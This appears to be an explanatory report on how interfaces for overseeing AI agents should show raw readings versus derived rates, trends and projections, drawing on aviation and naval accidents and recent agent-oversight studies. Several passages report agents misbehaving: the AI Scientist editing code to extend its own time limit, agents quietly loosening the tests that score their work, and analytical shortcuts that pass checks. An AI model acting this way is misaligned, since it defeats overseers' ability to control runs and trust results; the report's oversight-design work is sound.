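# Derived quantities versus raw state in interfaces for overseeing AI agents

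## Raw readings, derived quantities and the overseer's job

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, with little human help. Agents now write software, run experiments and analyse data for hours or days at a stretch. Usually a person is still answerable for the result. This person, the overseer, watches or reviews the agent's work and can pause, redirect or stop it. The overseer almost always sees the work only through an interface, such as a dashboard, a log viewer or a page of counters.

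The designer of that interface can show two kinds of information. Raw state is values and records as the system captured them, with no comparison or calculation added, such as "412,000 tokens used" (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write text). A derived quantity is calculated from raw state, such as "90,000 tokens in the last ten minutes" or "about twenty minutes until the token budget runs out". Designers faced this choice long before AI agents, and most of the experiments on it come from naval command, aviation, process control and anaesthesia. Studies of tools for overseeing agents are recent, few and small.

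### What an agent leaves behind

The basic record of an agent's work is its trace, also called a trajectory or transcript, which contains the sequence of its reasoning, actions and results. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical trace grows. The language model writes a passage of reasoning, which may end in a call to a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and appends the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next passage from everything accumulated so far. This cycle of thought, action and observation repeats, so the trace is very long after a few hours.

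Interfaces can show other records alongside that sequence. In *AgentGUI*, an interface from ETH Zürich for people who run several agents at once, the overseer can open a feed of reasoning, tool requests and tool responses, a timeline of the run's elapsed time, a log of each model call with its token counts, a console showing the commands the agent ran, and previews of the files in its working folder (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026). Most of this is raw state, but the timeline is derived because its durations are calculated by subtracting start times from end times.

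The important information in a trace is rarely in one place. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for finding consequential decisions in agents' software work, gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset before analysing it. The choice may be reasonable, but it changes which population the analysis describes, and the evidence for it is spread across a message, a tool result and an intermediate file. The agent's reasoning text is not always reliable either. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one of the 17 experienced developers interviewed estimated that about one time in ten, an agent was confident but wrong about why it had done something.

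Live observation can catch mistakes early, but keeping it up often demands more than users can manage, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely followed logs or reasoning while an agent ran, and when they did, they skimmed. Some relied on indirect cues instead, suspecting that the agent had lost track of the task when a run went on abnormally long or a conversation had too many turns. These cues are informal derived quantities. To judge a run abnormally long, a developer had to compare it with a normal length held in memory. The findings may be dated, since the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Also, 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the group tended to give agents small, quick tasks, which the researchers suspect is why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. Skipping it is riskier on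 a run that lasts all night.

Reviewing only an agent's final output also has problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks, never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, or misread that evidence when they had it.

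Engineers named this kind of job supervisory control decades ago. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines it as a person interpreting what is happening with a computer's help and setting subgoals, which a computer then pursues automatically. The supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, notices when it fails or finishes, intervenes where necessary and learns from the experience. An agent's overseer has the same duties, which is the main reason for borrowing evidence from cockpits and control rooms. That evidence has limits, because agents, unlike an aircraft's fuel system, produce text about their intentions.

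### One gauge, read several ways

A car's fuel gauge illustrates the remaining terms. At two o'clock it reads 30 litres. This is a snapshot, the raw state at one moment. At three o'clock it reads 24 litres. If the driver uses the first reading as the baseline (the earlier moment, or normal value, with which one compares the present), the delta, or difference between the two snapshots, is six litres used. Dividing a delta by the time over which it occurred gives a rate, here six litres an hour. For an agent, one could also divide by steps taken or money spent.

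Dividing what is left by the rate of use gives a projection, which is an estimate of a future value or of the time until a limit is reached. Twenty-four litres at six litres an hour will last four hours, until seven in the evening.

At four o'clock the gauge reads 14 litres. The car has burned ten litres in the last hour because the road has started to climb. There is now a trend, meaning the direction and shape of change over a stated window. Over these two hours, the fuel has fallen at an increasing rate. The new projection is that the tank will be empty in 84 minutes, before half past five. The arithmetic at three o'clock was correct, but the projection wrongly assumed that the next hours would resemble the last one.

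This happened, with fatal results, to United Airlines Flight 173 on 28 December 1978. The aircraft circled near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. According to *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's history of the accident, the aircraft had about 13,332 pounds of fuel when the delay began, and investigators later estimated that it was burning about 220 pounds a minute. At that rate, the fuel would last about an hour. The flight deck had indicators for both fuel quantity and fuel flow, but no one ever related the two readings to the flying time needed to reach the airport.

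In the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the crew mostly talked about fuel as the amount on board at that moment. The captain told the airline's maintenance centre that there were about 7,000 pounds. Some minutes later the flight engineer told the first officer "five thousand", and shortly before 17:49 the captain gave the same figure. Later the flight engineer reported about three thousand, "and that's it". At 220 pounds a minute, 5,000 pounds would last less than 23 minutes. The first engine failed at 18:06:40, and all four had stopped by 18:13:21. The aircraft crashed about six miles short of the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

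This case is only limited evidence for displaying derived quantities. At 17:50:34, when the captain spoke of staying up another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer gave him a projection, answering that this would leave them really low on fuel. The crew went on circling. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to monitor the fuel state and to respond to the crew's advisories about it, because he was preoccupied with the landing gear. A display of minutes remaining would have spared the crew a division, but the captain might not have acted on it.

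### Endsley's three levels

The mental side of the job has a standard description, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley worked out for pilots in the late 1980s. Situation awareness, in that account, is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, set out the levels this way:

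- Level 1, perception: picking up the status, attributes and dynamics of the relevant elements in the environment.
- Level 2, comprehension: putting those elements together and grasping what they mean for one's goals.
- Level 3, projection: foreseeing what the elements will do, at least in the very near term.

Their running example is a fighter pilot who notices several enemy jets in a certain arrangement (level 1), recognises it as a known formation (level 2) and works out the likely attacks (level 3). On Flight 173, level 1 was knowing the fuel gauge read five thousand, level 2 was realising that this was very little fuel for what the crew still planned to do, and level 3 was foreseeing that the engines would stop before the plane reached the runway. Sun and colleagues apply the same three steps to people who oversee agents, but the monitors in their experiments are language models, so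 the results don't show how well people manage any of the steps.

Situation awareness exists in a person's head, not in the display, and researchers have methods for measuring it. A display can make each level easier or harder to reach. The table matches kinds of display to the levels, using an agent's budget of 600,000 tokens as the example. This matching follows from Endsley's definitions, not from experiments.

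| Display | What the overseer sees | Level it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 412,000 tokens used | Perception of status |
| Delta | 90,000 more than ten minutes ago | Perception of change |
| Rate | 9,000 tokens a minute | Perception of change; comprehension, if the overseer knows what is normal |
| Trend | Use per minute has doubled in half an hour | Comprehension, and the material for projection |
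| Projection | About 21 minutes to the limit at the present rate | Projection |

Roughly, a snapshot supports perception, while understanding and anticipation need some comparison over time. Even for perception, a lone snapshot falls a little short, because level 1 already includes "dynamics". An experienced person can get more from a snapshot than a novice can, because long practice has taught them what to compare it with. For example, a pilot who knows the aircraft's usual fuel burn can convert one fuel reading into minutes of flying time. Endsley and Jones call such stored knowledge a mental model, which experts use to cope with incomplete information. Overseers of agents have less of it to draw on, because the agents change every few months and the same agent may take ten minutes over one task and six hours over the next.

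### What a calculation buys, and what it costs

The case for computing changes for the overseer rests on the limits of attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine new information. To get a rate from raw readings, an overseer has to remember the earlier value and its time, subtract and divide, all while attending to something else. Endsley and Jones count projection among the most taxing parts of situation awareness and advise designers to support it directly. For example, they recommend showing a pilot the time and distance that the remaining fuel allows, rather than leaving the pilot to work these out from fuel, speed and altitude. They offer several of their guidelines as hypotheses drawn from a model of cognition, so their advice carries less weight than a test comparing displays would.

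The nearest thing to such a test for AI agents is a small study by Zhao and colleagues, in which eight people answered questions about finished traces, using AgentGUI for one trace and an existing dashboard for another. Answers took 90 seconds on average with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. On questions about where the run's time had gone, the difference was 59 seconds. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, so its arrangement evidently affected how quickly people answered. But the study compared two whole interfaces, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the computed timeline. It also didn't test whether people would notice a live run going wrong.

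But every computed value leaves something out. Dividing Flight 173's total fuel by its total burn rate gives one time for the whole aircraft, yet each engine normally drew on its own set of tanks, and the first engine quit more than six minutes before the last. A computed value also has the faults of the readings it is based on. The gauge for total fuel moved in steps of 1,000 pounds, about four and a half minutes of flying, so a display reading "23 minutes" would have looked much more exact than it was. Endsley and Jones point out that people who know their picture of a situation is poor tend to hold back and look for more information. A number that looks too exact can keep them from realizing that they need to do so.

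The omissions can be larger with agents, because much of what goes wrong isn't captured by any number. In one example from Sun and colleagues, an alteration replaces an exact-match test with a looser test for similar meaning. The program's existing tests still pass, but the score it reports now measures something different. Token rates, step counts and minutes remaining could look normal throughout. Only someone who reads the code or the relevant part of the trace will find this change, or the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

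Raw state is not a safe default either. Desmond and colleagues built their viewer because the raw record of a run is "not an ideal format for human analysis and oversight", but they kept a raw mode alongside the formatted one. Endsley and Jones, drawing on aviation, similarly favour integrating low-level data and removing what is irrelevant, but they warn against automatic filters that hide information according to the goal of the moment. They also want the underlying specifics to stay available, since a low-level detail may be what lets an experienced person recognise a pattern.

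So a designer can show both the derived quantity and the raw reading. A screen can show "about 21 minutes to the limit" with "412,000 of 600,000 tokens" beneath it in smaller type, and a click on either can open the calls that used the tokens. Moving from a summary value to the records behind it in this way is called drill-down. The designer still has to decide what the overseer sees first and what sits one click away. An overseer worried about the budget wants the minutes on top, but one who suspects that the agent has quietly changed the test it is being scored on should see the edited file first.

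## Finding which judgements depend on change

The overseer's decisions determine what belongs at the top of the screen. The overseer of an AI agent has four options: let it run, ask it something, redirect it or stop it. The first step in designing or reviewing an interface is to list the judgements needed to choose between these options and ask whether the overseer could make each one from a single reading.

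A quick way to check whether a judgement depends on change is to imagine two runs with the same current reading but different histories. Suppose 40 of a program's tests are failing in both runs, but an hour ago 200 were failing in the first and three in the second. Most overseers would leave the first run alone and look closely at the second, so this judgement depends on change. Now suppose the agent in both runs has just asked to delete a customer database that has nothing to do with its task. The current reading is enough for an overseer to refuse, whatever happened earlier.

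Developers' reasons for intervening are a good source for the list. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers reported watching their coding agent's output and intervening when needed. They intervened mainly when the agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Some also intervened over excess time or cost, and 63% of this group wanted the agent to check in when its time or token use exceeded expectations, a larger share than among the other developers.

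Only some of these reasons can be judged from a single reading. A list of the files an agent has edited can show whether it has left its scope, provided someone wrote down what the scope was. One reading of its spending can also show whether it has overspent. Whether it is going to overspend depends on how fast it is spending, and judging its "direction" takes readings from at least two points in time.

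Overseers also need to notice drift early, because correcting an agent partway through is unreliable. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent given the right context still didn't get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If that is common, an overseer who notices drift late may lose the whole run. Early in a drift, though, a snapshot of a bad run can look much like one of a good run.

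### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, divide oversight into three practices. Steering sets an agent's task, permissions and limits before it starts. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and intervening. Post-hoc auditing reconstructs what happened afterwards. Their examples come from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. (Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two sources aren't fully independent.)

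Auditors often need raw state more than change. In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's norm is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's allowed margin. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. The shortcut was visible in the averaging step of the code but would not have shown up in any rate or trend.

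Other auditing questions are about change, such as why an agent relaxed a constraint or switched strategy halfway through. To answer them, the auditor first has to find where the change happened. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which was asked to find the two US cities farthest apart where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A list of the points at which the plan or the constraints changed would at least show an auditor where to start.

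Real-time monitoring depends most on change. Passi and Singh describe it as continuously tracking changes, gauging their impact and intervening before small failures grow. Among other problems, the overseer looks for an agent stuck in a loop. This can't be detected from a single step, because each retry can look like a sensible attempt.

The main example concerns the data that an agent analyses. The task is to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg planted, or "swing", with the leg in the air. The leg's position in one video frame isn't enough to tell which it is, since a leg halfway along its path could be standing there or passing through. The analysis therefore converts positions into speeds, smooths them and treats the leg as moving when its speed is above 20 millimetres a second. Before trusting the results, the lead researcher, Ryo, looks at a plot of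 the left and right front legs over two seconds. In a walking fly, one line rises as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong.

Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring, though this team didn't watch its agents continuously and mostly examined outputs and logs after a run. The example is better evidence about which cue an expert wants than about whether someone could use it live. The plot can also mislead. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The lines would still alternate and the curve would still look plausible, so an overseer would have to check the actual frame numbers to find the fault.

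Steering mostly concerns state, such as which folders the agent may open, which services it may call, and how much computing time it may use. But setting a sensible budget also depends on change, because it takes some knowledge of how quickly earlier runs used theirs. Intuition about this can be wrong. Ryo expected an agent with a sparse prompt to explore more and produce more output, but in a small experiment the agent with the detailed prompt used more tokens.

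The overseer also needs to know whether a limit has changed since the start. Passi and Singh recall that when Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have. A display of "time remaining" calculated from the edited limit would have shown no problem, so the interface should show changes to the limit separately.

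### The USS *Vincennes*

The best-known case of people misjudging a direction of change occurred on 3 July 1988, when the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, was heading towards the ship and did not answer warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what to do after learning of the possible threat. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes comments from senior officers who reviewed the findings.

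The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, between 15 and 12 miles, a member of the team in the ship's combat information centre reported that it was descending, when it was actually climbing. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after this first report of a descent. The man who made the report had earlier put the altitude at about 11,000 feet, and the aircraft was above 13,000 feet at the moment of firing, so subtracting one figure from the other would have shown a climb.

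Rogers could not have learned much from the altitude alone. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) explain in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that naval officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and consider one below 10,000 feet more of a potential threat. Between those heights, they need other evidence. A single reading of 30,000 feet is strong evidence that an aircraft isn't a threat, but at 13,000 feet the rate and direction of change can help an officer decide. Whether a judgement depends on change can therefore vary with the reading. The same is true of an agent's budget, where 5% used rarely needs further checking but 70% used might.

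Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy examine a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screen. He also wanted a senior officer in the control room to confirm or refute important reports, especially any that changed the understanding of the situation when the captain was close to firing. The second recommendation would apply even to a ship with the display.

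But Crowe did not think the altitude error had decided the outcome. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have come down and attacked, and Rogers testified that the reported descent was one piece of information among many. Crowe put more weight on six other problems, including the surface battle, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. One of the six was that the aircraft was heading straight for the ship and its range was "relentlessly closing". This was also information about change, and it supported the wrong conclusion even though it was correct. Crowe made his argument in a document that cleared the captain of blame, which is a reason for some caution, but his point about the aircraft's position doesn't depend on that.

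There is also doubt about why the crew got the direction wrong. The investigation could not reconcile the reported descent with the recorded data, and it suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, recounts an objection from a medical team that visited the ship. Five people at five consoles had described a descent, and the team thought it highly implausible that all of them had misperceived their displays in the same way. (The investigation counted the man who made the report and three others, and it wasn't clear that they had reached the conclusion independently.)

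Air Force Captain Kristen Dotterway proposed a different explanation in a master's thesis. A US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was descending elsewhere in the area, and Dotterway argued that the ship's computer system had swapped the two aircraft's identification numbers. On this account, the crew correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. Roberts and Dotterway explored the possibility further in *The Vincennes incident*, more than five years after the event. Roberts doubts that anyone will ever settle the matter.

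The two explanations have different consequences for design. If stress distorted the crew's reading of the numbers, displaying "ascending" might have corrected them. If they had the wrong aircraft selected, the display would have shown "descending", and their mistaken conclusion would have seemed more certain. The same could happen to someone overseeing a dozen agents with similar names, which is a reason to put a run's identity right next to any change computed for it.

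### The Navy's new display

The shootdown led the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers began by measuring how experienced officers performed with existing equipment. Hutchins and colleagues describe how six pairs of officers, acting as a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each scenario contained 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest among many others. The number of tactically significant errors averaged 14 and ranged from nine to 22. On average, the officers took only half the actions their rules of engagement required.

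In some of the errors, officers misremembered how contacts were changing. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers recalled a descending aircraft as ascending, or an approaching one as moving away. They also confused track numbers, the labels that identify each contact, recalling 7003 as 7033, and attached past events to the wrong contact. Existing displays made such mistakes easy. To notice a descent, an officer had to remember that contact 7022 had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read its current altitude of 10,000 feet and subtract, all while cycling through three or four other contacts.

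Most of the errors, though, were omissions. Officers failed to issue a warning, or to take a defensive measure when an approaching aircraft came within firing range. Hutchins and colleagues attributed many of these to overload and to the difficulty of remembering which actions the team had already taken. A display of trends would help with these problems only indirectly, by freeing some attention.

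The programme then designed its own display. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed an early version to experienced officers for comment. It plotted a contact's altitude, speed or range over the previous 12 minutes and described some changes in words, with alerts such as "Descending rapidly" and "Turned inbound". The later version that Morrison and colleagues describe has a small arrow beside each contact's altitude, showing whether it is increasing, constant or decreasing. Users of conventional displays had to infer this trend, which Morrison and colleagues call a critical feature for judging intent. The later version also has a track history, a side view of the contact's past altitude and range that replays each time an officer selects the contact.

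Morrison and colleagues tested a version of the display with eight expert teams. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual equipment alone and two with the new display added, in varying order. At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. Late in a scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then.

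With the display, the teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The display made no difference to how often they warned contacts or illuminated them with radar, but some of the experts doubted that these were good measures, since a commander who understood the situation might prefer not to provoke anyone. Team members had less need to read sensor data aloud to each other, and a smaller share of their clarifying questions concerned speed and altitude. The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

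These results support the display as a whole. The researchers lacked the resources to test its modules separately, and some of the benefits have other plausible explanations. One module charted which actions to take against a contact and when, using colours to mark those already done. That module alone could easily explain the timelier defensive action. Even the drop in questions about speed and altitude may be partly due to a better layout of current values.

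The arrow may not have been in the experiment. The version Morrison and colleagues tested was earlier than the one they describe and included a module, later dropped, that compared each contact with typical threats. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a version with this module, which is therefore probably close to the one tested. That version has the track history, but its summary panel lists altitude among a contact's current values, and the description of the panel mentions no arrow. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for showing a contact's history and no evidence for the arrow. TADMUS better supports the first step, finding the judgements that depend on change, because officers using the old equipment misremembered the direction of change in the baseline tests.

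### Signs of an unmet need

An easier method is to watch how people work around the display they have, since few teams that build tools for agents can run a baseline experiment with naval officers. For *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, Smallman and Cook (2013) studied supervisors in two fields by visiting an oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas and interviewing 27 experts on unmanned military systems at four sites.

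The military experts reported circling important values on their screens and writing down starting values to compare with later ones. In process control, some experts fitted small graphs beside the live readings. Smallman and Cook also cite earlier observations of nuclear plant operators, who printed their control screens and wrote down values to work out how things had changed. These people were calculating changes and trends by hand because their displays didn't. A designer can learn from each handwritten number which value to compute and which baseline to compare it with.

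People who oversee agents should show the same signs. Someone who writes down the token count before lunch wants to know how fast the agent is using tokens. Someone who keeps an old copy of a file open in another window wants to see the edits. A display could help the developers who grew suspicious of abnormally long runs by showing how long similar tasks usually take.

Watching people work is safer than asking them what they want. Smallman and Cook note that participants in earlier naval experiments underestimated the value of a display that picked out changes, even though they did far better with it after an interruption. They argue that people overestimate how much they can take in from a realistic, up-to-the-second picture. An overseer who asks for a live feed of everything the agent does may be making the same mistake.

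Smallman and Cook also distinguish reactive from proactive monitoring. In reactive monitoring, supervisors wait for an alarm and then diagnose the problem, often under time pressure and with more alarms coming in. In proactive monitoring, they decide beforehand what to watch, start from a hypothesis such as "the process is stable" and look for departures from normal before these become critical. Smallman and Cook found much the same reactive routine in both fields. The experts knew the advantages of proactive monitoring, but to the extent they managed it, they did so despite their displays.

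Most alarms test a single reading against a fixed threshold, so the warning time depends on how fast the reading is changing. Suppose an alarm goes off when an agent has used 90% of a 600,000-token budget. The overseer has an hour to respond if the agent is using 1,000 tokens a minute, but less than seven minutes if it is using 9,000. An alarm that took the rate into account could give the same warning time in both cases, as long as the rate stayed steady.

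The evidence for proactive monitoring is weaker than the evidence that people work around their displays. Smallman and Cook assembled the proactive routine from expert opinion, military doctrine and earlier literature, but in this work they didn't test whether supervisors who follow it catch more problems. They were also developing trend icons to support the routine, funded by a maker of process-control equipment. They concede that a supervisor who watches a short list of indicators may be slower to notice a problem the list doesn't cover. This weakness matters a great deal for overseeing agents, because an agent that quietly alters a test can leave every number on the list looking normal.

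### Sorting an overseer's judgements

The table applies the check to some common judgements about agents. The sorting is based on reasoning about the cases above, not on experiments with overseers. When a decision is hard to undo, it is safer to assume the overseer needs both kinds of information. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers who tried early versions of the TADMUS display wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to fire. Someone about to discard six hours of an agent's work will probably want the same.

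| Judgement | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent opened a file or service that is off limits? | State settles it | One entry in the log is enough |
| Is the agent waiting for permission? | State settles it | The current status answers the question |
| Did the finished analysis use an acceptable method? | State settles it | Someone has to read the code |
| Is the agent stuck in a loop? | Change settles it | Each retry can look sensible alone |
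| Is the agent fixing more tests than it breaks? | Change settles it | Forty failures may be better or worse than an hour ago |
| Will the budget last? | Both needed | The answer depends on what is left and how fast it is going |
| Has the agent weakened the test that scores its work? | Both needed | A comparison finds the edit, and reading the lines reveals its effect |
| Has the agent drifted from the task? | Both needed | The overseer has to compare recent work with the original instruction |
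| Is it better to redirect the agent or start again? | Both needed | The choice depends on when the trouble began and how much sound work exists now |

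## Computing changes, rates and trends from an agent's trace

To judge change, an overseer needs values that are not in the trace, so software has to calculate them. The arithmetic is mostly subtraction and division. It is harder to choose which readings to compare, how far apart they should be and what to divide by, because each choice can change what the overseer concludes.

In this invented example, a coding agent has a budget of 1,500,000 tokens to repair a program with 70 tests. Every ten minutes, software records how many tests pass and how many tokens the agent has used. The other columns are calculated from those two.

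| Minute | Tests passing | Newly passing | Tokens used | Tokens since last reading | Tokens per newly passing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | 100,000 | – | – |
| 10 | 52 | 12 | 210,000 | 110,000 | 9,200 |
| 20 | 60 | 8 | 340,000 | 130,000 | 16,250 |
| 30 | 64 | 4 | 500,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 66 | 2 | 700,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 66 | 0 | 950,000 | 250,000 | undefined |

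The deltas show that the agent's progress has slowed in every interval and has now stopped, while its token use has risen in every interval. In the last ten minutes, it used more tokens than in the first twenty, and no more tests passed. The last snapshot still looks healthy on its own, with 66 of 70 tests passing and more than a third of the budget left.

This doesn't prove that the agent is stuck. The last four tests may be the hardest, or the agent may be halfway through a rewrite that will fix them all.

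### From readings to rates

Written as formulas, with x₁ for the earlier reading, x₂ for the later one and Δt for the time between them, the fuel-gauge calculations are:

- delta = x₂ − x₁
- rate = (x₂ − x₁) / Δt
- time to a limit = (limit − x₂) / rate

Dividing one delta by another gives a rate, here tokens per newly passing test. It rises from 9,200 to 100,000 over the first four intervals. In the fifth, the divisor is zero, so the rate is undefined. Leaving the old figure of 100,000 on the screen would be the worst response, because it would look current. Stating the two deltas is safer, as in "no newly passing tests, 250,000 tokens used".

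There are two other ways to avoid dividing by zero. One is to widen the window. Over the last 20 minutes the agent used 450,000 tokens and gained two passing tests, or 225,000 tokens per test. The other is to invert the ratio and show newly passing tests per 100,000 tokens, which gives 10.9, 6.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0. The inverted ratio works whenever the agent has used any tokens, and it also handles broken tests better. With tokens per test, breaking two tests in the last interval would have given −125,000 and breaking ten would have given −25,000, so the milder setback would have had the more extreme number.

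The window used to compute the rate can change what the overseer does next. Suppose the agent has 550,000 tokens left and four failing tests to fix. At 100,000 tokens per test, it would need 400,000. At 225,000 per test, it would need 900,000 and would run out with two tests still failing.

Projections of the budget vary in the same way. If spending stays at the last interval's rate of 25,000 tokens a minute, the remaining 550,000 tokens will last 22 minutes. But spending grew by a quarter in each of the last two intervals. If that growth continues, the agent will use 312,500 tokens in the next ten minutes and about 39,000 a minute after that, so the budget will run out in about 16 minutes.

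### Short windows and long ones

Readings contain errors. Some tests are "flaky", meaning that they pass or fail partly by chance, so the count can change when the program hasn't. Let s be the standard deviation of the error in one reading, which is roughly its typical size. If the errors in two readings are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The variance of a two-point rate is therefore:

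2s² / Δt²

If s is one test, the typical error in a delta is the square root of two, or about 1.4 tests. In the example, the fall from two newly passing tests to none could easily be chance, but the fall from twelve to none could not. The 16-minute projection depends on the difference between successive deltas, which is noisier, with a variance of 6s². This noise matters little for tokens, which software can count almost exactly, but it would make a similar projection for tests very unreliable.

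A longer window reduces the error. One common method is to fit a straight line to several readings and use its slope as the rate. For n readings spaced d apart, the slope has variance:

12s² / (d²n(n² − 1))

With two readings, this is the same as the first formula. As n grows, the variance falls roughly as 1/n³, so doubling the number of readings cuts it to about an eighth.

The drawback is that the rate is out of date. A straight line fitted to a curve has about the same slope as the curve at the middle of the window, so the rate describes the agent as it was (n − 1)d/2 ago. The table shows the effect on the invented run at minute 50, again with s as one test.

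| Readings used | Rate describes the agent | Newly passing tests per 10 minutes | Typical error in that rate | Tokens per 10 minutes | Time to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 minutes ago | 0 | 1.4 | 250,000 | 22 minutes |
| 3 | 10 minutes ago | 1.0 | 0.7 | 225,000 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 15 minutes ago | 2.0 | 0.4 | 203,000 | 27 minutes |
| 6 | 25 minutes ago | 5.0 | 0.2 | 168,000 | 33 minutes |

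The bottom row has the smallest error but is the most misleading. It shows the agent gaining five tests every ten minutes, although the agent gained none in the last ten minutes and two in the ten before. Its projection of 33 minutes is about double the 16 minutes implied by the recent growth in spending. The error formula covers only faults in the readings, so the error doesn't show that the agent's behaviour has changed.

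Most of the gain in precision comes from using a longer window rather than from fitting a line. Subtracting the first reading from the last over the same 50 minutes gives a typical error of 0.28 tests per ten minutes, compared with 0.24 for the fitted line. A designer can therefore use subtraction, which is easier to explain to an overseer, with little loss of precision.

Rates can also be jumpy even when the counters are exact, because agents use resources unevenly. Reading one huge file can cause a spike in one short window and make the next look like a sudden improvement. A longer window smooths out these jumps but can obscure recent changes, so it often makes sense to compute both. In the example, the slowdown is clear only when the rate of zero over ten minutes is shown beside the rate of five over fifty minutes.

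### Baselines, round trips and denominators

At minute 50, the agent has gained 26 tests since the start and none since the previous reading. The first figure helps an overseer judge whether the run has been worthwhile, and the second helps them decide whether to let it continue. If a label such as "+26" omits its baseline, the overseer may use the figure for the wrong decision.

The baseline can also be a normal value from earlier runs, but what counts as normal depends heavily on the agent. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,500 traces from five combinations of agent software and language model, each run on the same 500 programming tasks. The median run took 14 steps with one combination and 33 with another. A baseline from the first would make ordinary runs of the second look abnormally long.

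The total can also change, like the time limit that the AI Scientist tried to extend, so it needs the same separate display. If the agent in the example deleted the four failing tests, the pass rate would rise to 100%, but the delta in passing tests would still be zero. A counter that restarts from zero after a crash will produce a large negative delta, which the software should treat as a gap in the record.

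Subtracting one snapshot from another gives only the net change. If the agent fixed three tests and broken three others between minutes 40 and 50, the number of passing tests would be the same in both snapshots. A file that the agent creates at minute 41 and deletes at minute 47 appears in neither snapshot, even if it held a customer's passwords. To catch changes that are later reversed, software has to count events in the trace, such as every file created and every file deleted. This count measures gross change, but harmless temporary files can swamp it.

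Shu and colleagues' system, TraceProbe, keeps part of this information. It labels an edit "survived" if it lasts until the end of the run and "reverted" if a later edit to the same file overwrites it. The median share of actions that left a surviving change ranged from 17% to 36% across the five setups. The "reverted" label needs careful interpretation because it also applies when an agent improves its own first draft. Labels are final only when the run ends, so a live display could show at most which edits have not yet been overwritten.

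A rate can be calculated per unit of time or per step. Rates over time are useful for deadlines, but ten minutes spent waiting for a slow test suite look the same as ten minutes of failed attempts. Rates per step leave out the waiting, but the amount of work in a step varies. In Shu and colleagues' data, the median run of OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 24 steps and 41 tool calls, while the median run of one setup using the agent OpenCode had 33 of each. Rates per step are therefore fine for comparing an agent with itself an hour ago, but not for comparing it with a different agent.

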